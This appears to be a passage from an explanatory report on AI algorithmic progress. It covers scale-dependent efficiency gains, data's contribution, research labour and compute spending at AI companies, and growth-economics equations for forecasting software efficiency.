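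The Transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88 percent of the log gain. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress and Chinchilla to 8 to 16 months. If the compute needed halves every eight months, those are gains of just under 8× for the Transformer and 2× to 4× for Chinchilla. The newer Chinchilla estimate agrees with the older one, but the newer Transformer estimate, 352×, is over forty times the older one. The older study assumed that better software saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so it could not represent an advantage that grows with scale.

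### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformers in the scaling experiments had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. According to Ho, the Transformer runs stayed below about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, so an estimate at 10^23 FLOP extrapolates by at least five orders of magnitude. Ho agrees with the general argument but warns against relying too much on one paper.

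Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by widening and narrowing the gap between them by 25 percent. If the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If the researchers instead hold the constant a fixed, which shifts the curves even where they have data, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. The scale-dependent share of the gain is much better supported than the total. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain in every case, and the share stayed near 90 percent between versions of the paper, while the total fell from 6,930× in an earlier abstract to 3,360×.

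The field also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs. With as much tuning, LSTMs might have scaled better, and the gap between the two architectures might be smaller.

The study may also understate scale dependence, because it treats mixture of experts as a constant gain of at most 2×. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites two other studies that disagree widely about the size of the gain but both find that it keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

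The revised total is still smaller than 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenizers, errors in the slopes or many small innovations could explain the difference. It may not need an explanation, because a 6.5-fold difference over a decade is well within the original estimate's error.

If gains from better algorithms do grow with the size of the training run, developers with small budgets have gained far less from them than the frontier companies. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold in about a decade, compared with about 32-fold for chips over the same period under Moore's law.

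### If training compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why this matters for the future. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms. As an extreme case of scale dependence they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. In this capped formula, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them.

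Suppose T stays at 100, in arbitrary units, while researchers triple A every year.

| Year | A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

Capability keeps tripling under the product formula, but under the capped formula it stops at T², here 10,000, and further research has no effect until the company buys more compute. If T then doubles to 200, capability under the capped formula quadruples to 40,000. An observer who divides capability by compute would see measured efficiency double from 100 to 200 and might credit that year's researchers, although the algorithms did not change.

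Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's study conclusively refutes the product formula. The study does show that the curves for LSTMs and Transformers were not parallel over the range of the experiments. But the capped formula implies much faster growth in measured efficiency than the experiments found. Under that formula, efficiency grows in proportion to T once compute is the limit, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew only as about T^0.39. The experiments also don't show a hard ceiling.

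Tillman reached a less extreme estimate by using the first version of the study to compare history with a world in which training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The total gain is 21,400× with growing compute and 155× with compute held constant. On a log scale the constant-compute gain is half as large, so the doubling time is about 13 months instead of 7. Nearly all of the 155× still comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

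The past record might be a poor guide to progress without compute growth, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies were scaling up. A company that expects to have ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for the best method at today's scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have no reason to design methods for scales they would never reach. They could look for methods that work well at their current scale, and might find more than the past record suggests.

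It is hard to tell how many efficiency improvements researchers would find with less compute. DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. The shortage may have directed DeepSeek's research towards efficiency, but Josephson points out that its most important methods were compute-dependent, meaning they work best in large runs. Although DeepSeek had less compute than Meta, its runs were still enormous by the standards of a few years earlier.

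Scale also affects which methods researchers notice. A method that helps only slightly in a small test may lose to a carefully tuned older one, and researchers may discard it. Tillman argues that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would have discovered the Transformer by now. On this view, each increase in compute makes more methods discoverable. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still find methods that are discoverable at current scales, but nobody knows how many remain. Tillman therefore thinks scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress at constant compute.

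### Does frequent measurement remove the problem?

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the distortion is small in practice. He accepts that a gain measured after a large increase in compute overstates the progress to expect with fixed compute. But the size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the old software and the new, and he guesses that AI companies compare their software every few months.

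Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 software that this software would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. It reports a gain of 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 software and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 software would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

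In this example, the yearly comparison overstates the gain by a third. If the company instead measured every three months, and its software and compute each improved at a steady rate, compute would grow only 1.32-fold between measurements and each comparison would cover a quarter of the year's software changes. The overstatement would then be about 2 percent a quarter, or 7 percent over the year.

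The error is larger if the advantage of new software depends more strongly on scale. Suppose a year's new software is still worth 2.5× at the old scale, but its advantage grows as steeply as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If compute triples, the yearly comparison gives 2.5 × 3^0.39, or about 3.8×, which overstates the log growth rate by almost half. Measuring quarterly would reduce the overstatement to about an eighth of that rate, provided the changes arrive evenly. If one large change accounts for most of the year's gain, measuring more often helps only if the company tests that change before its compute has grown much.

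Frequent comparison works mainly because old and new software share most of their methods. When two recent models from the same company are compared, both are Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. It does not cancel out in a study that compares 2023 with 2012, which makes the older estimate of 3× a year more vulnerable than estimates based only on models since 2023. Nearly all of those models used Transformers and came after Chinchilla. The recent estimates could still include scale-dependent gains from mixture of experts or reinforcement learning. Tillman notes that reinforcement learning works poorly in small models because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before there is any success to reward. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

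Tracking one fixed level of performance also avoids the problem, because the runs being compared get smaller over time. The 700-fold gain since 2019 in reaching GPT-2's loss cannot come from larger runs, or from the switch to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe the gain as a fall in training time, so faster code may account for some of it. The gain is still evidence that researchers have found large improvements that work at a modest scale.

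### Better data

Much of the measured gain may not come from better algorithms. Studies usually credit software with any improvement that compute cannot explain. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this remainder comes from data, so forecasters should separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms.

Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs much better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models) on mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it close in form to the benchmarks. Qwen3's dataset was larger too, so some of the improvement came from extra training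 compute.

Millidge thinks the contribution of data is easy to miss because developers improve data and scale together. Probably nobody has trained a model of GPT-4's size on data like GPT-3's to see how much worse it would be. Companies' spending also suggests that they value data highly. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as Millidge could tell. He admits that his case rests on experience in the field, not detailed evidence. He also makes an exception to his argument for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though he says this depends heavily on good datasets.

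Ho accepts much of this argument and finds the point about large savings from synthetic data and distillation the strongest. But he is not convinced that data explains the whole gain, because some studies try to exclude models that learned this way and still find very fast efficiency growth. The 2024 study tried to separate the two sources and credited most progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Ho concludes that data and scale dependence both matter. He gives data more credit for the most recent gains, because capabilities improved in the year before February 2026, when he was writing, without much growth in training compute.

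Millidge proposed directly testing the effects of data and model design by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did nearly this in their small training runs and found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from design. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

Multiplying the two gains gives 1.9× a year, which is too high. When Patel and Han changed the design and the data together, efficiency rose by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. As in Gundlach's ablations, the separate gains taken together exceed the combined gain. The 15× is also far below the 700× at GPT-2's loss, though both figures are for small runs over almost the same period. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, since Patel and Han used multiple-choice questions. Their designs were also typical public ones with limited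 tuning.

Their results support Millidge for small models but are weaker evidence about large ones. A small model can store little of its training text, so removing poor text helps it a lot. A large model can store more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Tillman cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering works best. If so, the data gain in a run of 10^26 FLOP could be well below 12×, while scale-dependent design changes would yield much larger gains than they do at 10^19. Patel and Han also note that many design changes keep large runs from breaking down, which is a benefit that small runs would not show.

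The gain from data also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older collection of Reddit-linked pages. Patel and Han attribute this partly to their benchmarks, which consist of questions in ordinary English, so training on patents or code does little to raise scores. A test of programming would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

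Most of the newer datasets in the experiment are also selected from Common Crawl, a single collection of web pages, and researchers can only improve a fixed collection so much. Companies now pay for new kinds of data, including expert-written solutions and simulated websites where models practise tasks. Patel and Han tested neither these nor synthetic data, so their 12× figure excludes the sources that further progress in data may depend on.

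## How much labour and experiment compute has AI research used?

Each year, staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly doubled or tripled, and their spending on compute has grown three- or fourfold. These figures are only rough guides to research labour and experiment compute, because the staff numbers include salespeople and the compute spending includes serving customers. The developers that have disclosed enough to check use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models.

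### From an idea to a training run

Suppose a researcher thinks a model could skip part of its attention calculation without losing accuracy. Before a company uses the idea in a released model, it might go through these stages (the amounts of compute are invented):

| Stage | Labour | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Read earlier work, decide what to change | Almost none |
| Code | Write the new version, check that it runs | A few chips for minutes |
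| Small tests | Choose settings, compare with the old design | 20 runs of 10^19 FLOP |
| Larger tests | Study how the gain changes with scale | 5 runs of 10^22 FLOP |
| Combined test | Check that the change works alongside others | One run of 10^24 FLOP |
| Final run | Watch for problems, fix faults | One run of 10^26 FLOP |

Every stage of research takes labour, but compute use rises steeply towards the end. Researchers drop most ideas along the way, so a company runs many small tests for each change it adopts.

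OpenAI's team prepared for about a year before the final run of GPT-4.5, and the project took hundreds of people, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which contains notes on a public discussion among team members. The team started from GPT-4's design and added changes one at a time, according to the Japanese site Timewell. OpenAI calls its larger tests de-risking runs, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes a team member saying that several were "very large".

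The final run also needed labour. When several faults appeared at once, the engineers voted on the likely cause. The real cause, which had received the fewest votes, was a bug in a basic summation function of PyTorch, a public software library. Fixing the bug resolved all the faults.

Developers often have to repeat tests for each new model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that there is little theory to predict the best settings for reinforcement learning, so the team had to find them by experiment for each base model. In another stage of post-training, trying a full range of learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 chips per job, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days.

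### Why small tests mislead

Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, said that some changes look good at small scale but fail at large scale. According to Timewell, a promising result can even reverse.

Suppose a new method multiplies efficiency by 1.25 at 10^19 FLOP, but this multiplier falls by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^21 FLOP the multiplier is 1.01. At 10^26 FLOP it is 0.60, so a company that adopted the method because of a test at 10^19 FLOP would need 1.67 times as much compute as with its old method. Tests at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP would reveal the decline, unless random variation between runs hid it.

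Small tests can also make a useful idea look worthless, as the early tests of multi-query attention did. Larger tests make both mistakes less likely, but each one uses compute that could have run many small ones.

### How many people do the research?

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 2× a year for OpenAI, 2.4× for Anthropic and 1.4× for Google DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's staff counts, it estimates 1.7× for OpenAI and 3× for Anthropic. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a log growth rate of 0.85 for OpenAI since late 2022, which is 2.3× a year.

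The counts are uncertain. Epoch AI takes them from company disclosures and media reports, which appear irregularly. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms have given figures for OpenAI about twice as high as those in media reports, and these firms don't publish their methods.

Headcount is also a poor proxy for the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected staff numbers for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but their source does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. Headcount would still give the right growth rate if researchers were a constant share of employees, but that share has probably fallen as the companies have gained customers. Epoch AI studied job advertisements and found that the recent increase was concentrated in technical roles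 that help clients use AI.

If a company doubles its staff in a year while researchers fall from 50 to 40 percent of the total, it has only 1.6 times as many researchers. Headcount growth of 2× to 3× a year is therefore more likely to overstate the growth of human research labour than to understate it. Since 2025, headcount has also left out the growing amount of research work that AI models do.

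### Where research compute goes

The best-known estimate of how a frontier company divides its compute is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also put research compute at $1 billion, but this was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Together with training, this made $5 billion for research and development.

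It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $350 million. Final runs for all models released over roughly the following year cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of spending on research and development compute.

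The result doesn't depend much on the two-year assumption. Spreading research costs over one year would raise the share to about 12 percent, and spreading them over four would lower it to 7 percent. The spending figures are a greater weakness, because they come from documents shown to investors in September 2024 and so include projections for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. For most models they converted an estimate of training compute into dollars:

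cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, estimated at 15 to 35 percent for most pretraining runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H800 chips, at 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $22 million.

Direct measurements from the Olmo 3 project provide a check. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that training and development used 8.34 million chip-hours, including 1.49 million for the final runs.

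| Developer | Period | Measure | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Olmo 3 | Whole project | Chip-hours | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Spending | 22.6% | 77.4% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share falls to about 12 percent. That figure is somewhat too low, because it still counts MiniMax's other research spending on video. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

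For the three companies, the last column also includes synthetic data and models that were never released, as well as experiments. It measures money or time instead of operations, and chips often sit idle during research while people fix bugs or wait for the next job. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilization of its final runs, it would account for about 82 percent of the operations instead of 90.

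Morrison and colleagues break down the Olmo 3 figures by stage. Development took 68.5 percent of the chip-hours in pretraining, where the final runs are very large, and over 91 percent in every stage of post-training. The highest share, 97.5 percent, was in mid-training, when a model learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset and the team tries many mixtures of data. These figures exclude 4.9 million hours that the team used to generate synthetic data on a different type of chip.

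Development took only about half the compute for earlier models from the same institute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to added training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. This can't be the whole explanation, because development also took well over half of the compute for pretraining alone.

If the ratio of experiments to final runs changes this much, researchers can't infer experiment compute from the size of released models. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development probably took more compute once experiments are included. Whitfill and Wu had little choice but to use the size of released models, and assumed that research compute was always a third of the compute in a company's training runs. In the OpenAI estimate for 2024, everything outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. Even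 if only part of that was for experiments, the level of research compute they assumed could be many times too low. Their growth rate would still be right if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the Olmo figures suggest it has not.

### How fast has compute grown?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from $30 million in 2017, according to a Bloomberg headline carried by *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. That is average growth of 2.3× a year. Growth has been faster recently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the 2026 figure at roughly triple the 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives Anthropic's growth rate as 4× a year.

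AI companies' total compute spending includes inference for customers, so it can grow faster than their research spending. Research and development accounted for about 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 ($5 billion of $6.8 billion). It accounted for about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025 ($4.1 billion of $6.8 billion), according to figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports. If a company tripled its total spending while the research share fell from 74 to 60 percent, its research spending would grow only 2.4×.

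Each dollar buys more operations as chips improve. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a rate of about 1.3× a year. A company that triples its spending in a year can therefore perform about 3.9 times as many operations.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than this. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Leading developers' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and less than that a year earlier. Its share can't keep growing like this for long. If OpenAI began with an eighth of the supply and its compute grew 3.9× a year while the world's grew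 2.5×, it would need every AI chip in the world in under five years.

### How much compute does one innovation take?

Company totals don't show how much compute it takes to develop a particular improvement. Peter Barnett, of MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and, where he could, added up the compute used to train all the models in that paper. He also recorded how much hardware the researchers used.

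Many innovations took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers did not have to train whole models to see whether performance suffered. But developing such methods can still require many chips for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

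Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, compute use grew 2.53× a year (95 percent interval 1.86× to 3.38×). But about half of the innovations in the dataset needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very strict.

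The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the dataset contains only successes. If researchers test ten ideas for each one that works, the compute behind a successful idea could be ten times what its paper reports. The first paper on a method also often leaves out the larger tests that persuade a company to adopt it, and those take the most compute. Barnett notes both problems, but he also points out that researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of what they used was unnecessary.

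Barnett's study covers published pretraining methods, so it is better evidence about the resources needed to find an idea than about those needed to turn many ideas into a frontier model. The small budgets in these papers are compatible with OpenAI spending billions of dollars on research compute.

### Spending on staff and on compute

Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of what leading companies spend on research staff and compute combined. At the midpoint, a company spends about $2 on compute for each $1 on research staff. Economic models of research use this share to estimate how much an increase in compute contributes to research.

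Anthropic's 2025 figures provide a rough check on compute's share of research spending. Of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, $4.1 billion went on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference, leaving $2.9 billion for everything else. If all of that had been researchers' pay, compute would have made up 59 percent of the combined research spending. The true share was probably higher, because much of the $2.9 billion must have gone on other staff, offices and data. But the expenses are inferred from a projected loss that may exclude pay in company shares, and including that pay would lower compute's share.

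AI research has come to use more compute relative to labour. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022, compute spending grew at a log rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. Compute spending per employee therefore grew at a log rate of 0.45, or 1.57× a year, which is nearly fourfold over three years. Because the price of compute also fell, the number of operations per employee roughly doubled each year.

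How much this changed the spending ratio depends on how pay changed. Suppose compute made up two-thirds of research spending at the end of three years. Its share at the start would have been about a third if average pay had stayed constant, or about half if pay had risen 25 percent a year. Both calculations assume that research staff grew as fast as total staff, and research compute as fast as total compute.

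### What outsiders cannot see

Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns is how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference, and they ask companies to publish this. Even if they did, outsiders would not know how companies divide experiment compute between small and large tests. A company that ran 1,000 tests of 10^21 FLOP, 50 of 10^23 and 5 of 10^25 would use 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, 89 percent of it on the five largest tests. Another company could use the same total for 56,000 tests of 10^21 FLOP. It would try far more ideas but learn much less about which ones work at scale.

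Company data also leave out the work of universities and other outside researchers. For example, language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision. Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and he suspects even this overstates the company's contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work.

Ho and Whitfill think both staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, company figures overstate how fast total research inputs have grown. For example, if companies and universities started with equal compute, and company compute grew 3.7× in a year while university compute grew 1.5×, the total would grow 2.6×. But this total counts company and university compute as equally useful, and academic ideas may be less likely to work at the scale of frontier models.

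Staff counts also do not reflect researchers' ability. A company that doubles its research staff by hiring beginners less than doubles its research labour, while one that does so by recruiting a rival's best people may more than double it. Differences in pay could give some indication of ability, but the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit. For the rest, they used sources such as job advertisements, news reports and salary websites, and took the pay of a single grade of research scientist to represent each company.

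## How can research inputs be turned into an equation for growth?

Forecasters usually use an equation from growth economics to relate software efficiency to research. Economists developed it to explain why industrialized countries kept adding researchers without growing any faster. It can also describe an AI company that multiplies its staff and compute every year and gets a steady rate of improvement.

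### Ideas get harder to find

In several growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. A country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate, and one that kept adding researchers would grow faster and faster. Charles Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that data from industrialized countries contradict these predictions. In his modified model, research still produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which in turn depends on population growth.

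*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in particular industries, products and firms. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, chip density would now double about every 40 days instead of every two years.

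More researchers might also fail to speed up growth because they are spread over more products. Jones's *Growth* (1998) reviews models in which a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so each product still gets the same number of researchers. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. This explanation also can't easily account for the record for a single product, such as chips. It is still relevant to counting an AI company's inputs, because a company that doubles its research staff to add a video model has not doubled the effort that goes into its language models.

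### The idea production function

Economists call an equation that links research to new discoveries an *idea production function*. With software efficiency as the output, Jones's version is

dS/dt = θ × R^λ × S^(1−β).

- dS/dt is how much software efficiency (S) rises per year at a given moment.
- R is research effort, a single index of everything that goes into research.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and depends on the units of R.
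- λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1 percent.
- β (beta) is the percentage by which the growth rate falls when efficiency rises by 1 percent and effort stays the same.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

g_S = θ × R^λ ÷ S^β.

If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, for example when two teams test the same idea. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its growth rate, and spreading the same total effort over more years produces more progress. Ten researchers working for ten years would then raise S^β about three times as much as a hundred researchers working for one year.

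If β is above 0, further gains get harder. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed amount of effort can sustain. With β = 0.5, efficiency has to quadruple before the growth rate halves. Past discoveries can still help in this case, because dS/dt doubles when S quadruples, but dS/dt would have to quadruple too to keep percentage growth the same. The models that Jones rejected have β = 0 and λ = 1. If β were negative, growth would speed up even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They and Jones write the exponent 1 − β as φ, so their condition φ < 1 is the same as β > 0.

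*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two reviews of earlier estimates from the wider economy. One found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more research inputs at once. Neither review is about AI, where both exponents could be different.

The equation also needs an output on the right scale. Erdil and colleagues recommend the equation for a quantity that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. S qualifies because it is a ratio of amounts of compute. A capability index that rises by a fixed number of points a year does not, so Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index score when they model capabilities this way.

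### Steady growth and the returns to research effort

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate, g_R. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

ln g_S = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln S.

The rate of change of each side over time is then

growth rate of g_S = λ × g_R − β × g_S.

In steady growth, g_S is constant, so the left side is zero and

g_S = (λ ÷ β) × g_R.

The ratio λ ÷ β is the *returns to research effort*, r. On a log scale, efficiency grows twice as fast as effort if r is 2, and half as fast if r is 0.5.

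When β is above 0, growth returns to this steady rate after a disturbance. If efficiency grows faster than r × g_R, growth slows because gains get harder more quickly than effort increases, and if efficiency grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. Near the steady rate, the gap shrinks at a rate of λ × g_R a year. If effort triples each year, half the gap closes in about 7.6 months when λ is 1, but takes more than three years when λ is 0.2. With a low λ, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth over a short period can therefore be a poor estimate of r.

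To see what r means for cumulative effort, separate the variables in the original equation and integrate between two dates:

S₂^β − S₁^β = β × θ × ∫ R^λ dt.

With λ = 1, the integral is the total effort between the two dates. If efficiency was much lower at the start than at the end, S^β is proportional to cumulative effort. Doubling cumulative effort then doubles S^β, which multiplies S by 2^(1/β), or 2^r, so efficiency doubles r times. With λ below 1, the same rule holds if effort has been growing steadily.

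### If effort stops growing

If λ = β = 1, then r is 1 and the equation becomes dS/dt = θ × R. As long as effort triples each year, efficiency also triples each year, doubling every 0.63 years. This is a log growth rate of 1.10 a year, so if S is set to 1 today, θ × R must currently be 1.10.

Now suppose the company stops adding researchers and compute. R stays constant, so S rises by 1.10 a year:

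S = 1 + 1.10 × t.

Efficiency reaches 2 after 0.9 years, 4 after another 1.8 years and 8 after a further 3.6 years. After three years it is 4.3, compared with 27 if effort had kept tripling. Research continues to produce improvements of the same absolute size, but each one is a smaller proportion of the company's existing efficiency.

For other values of β, each doubling at constant effort takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Companies with the same r can therefore slow down very differently. In each row below, r is 1, and efficiency tripled every year until effort stopped growing:

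| λ and β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.91 years | 1.82 years | 3.64 years |
| Both 0.5 | 0.75 years | 1.07 years | 1.51 years |
| Both 0.25 | 0.69 years | 0.82 years | 0.97 years |

The three histories would have looked identical while effort was tripling. Researchers can therefore estimate r from a record of steady growth, but they can't tell from it how sharply progress would slow if a company ran out of chips or people to hire. To estimate λ and β separately, they need data from periods when the growth of effort changed.

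### A one-off doubling of effort

Suppose instead that a company doubles its research effort overnight, perhaps by merging with a rival of the same size, and then goes on tripling it each year as before. With λ = β = 1, the growth rate doubles at once and then falls back:

| Years after the doubling | S without it | S with it | Ratio | Log growth rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
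| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.89 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 1.96 | 1.12 |

The company's efficiency ends up about twice what it would otherwise have been. Since its efficiency triples each year, this puts it 7.6 months ahead of its old path, and it keeps roughly that lead. In general, a one-off doubling of effort eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 2^r. With λ = β = 0.5, the gain is again twofold, but the growth rate rises by only 41 percent at first and takes longer to return to normal.

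Jones obtained the same result for national economies. Moving more of the workforce into research raises growth for a while and leaves people permanently richer, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. In the older models with β = 0, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate forever.

### Combining labour and compute

So far R has been a single number. Bloom and colleagues, whom Erdil and colleagues quote, gave up on several cases because they could not construct such a number. For example, they wanted to study the falling price of light, but the price depended on research into generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all of it.

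For AI, a count of researchers leaves out experiment compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why this matters for forecasts. In a simple model where research needs only thinking, AI systems do all of it, and effort rises in proportion to their efficiency, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. This model overstates the case for acceleration if better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute that experiments need.

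The simplest way to include both inputs is the *Cobb–Douglas* form:

R = L^a × E^(1−a),

where L is research labour, E is experiment compute and a is a number between 0 and 1. A 1 percent rise in labour always raises research effort by about a percent, however much labour and compute the company already has. On a log scale,

g_R = a × g_L + (1 − a) × g_E.

Suppose a is one-third. With compute held fixed, ten times as much labour raises R by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, and a thousand times as much raises it tenfold. Adding labour can therefore increase R without limit. This is a strong assumption when forecasters apply the formula to a company that suddenly has a thousand AI researchers for every human one.

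The *constant-elasticity* form lets forecasters choose how easily one input replaces the other:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ).

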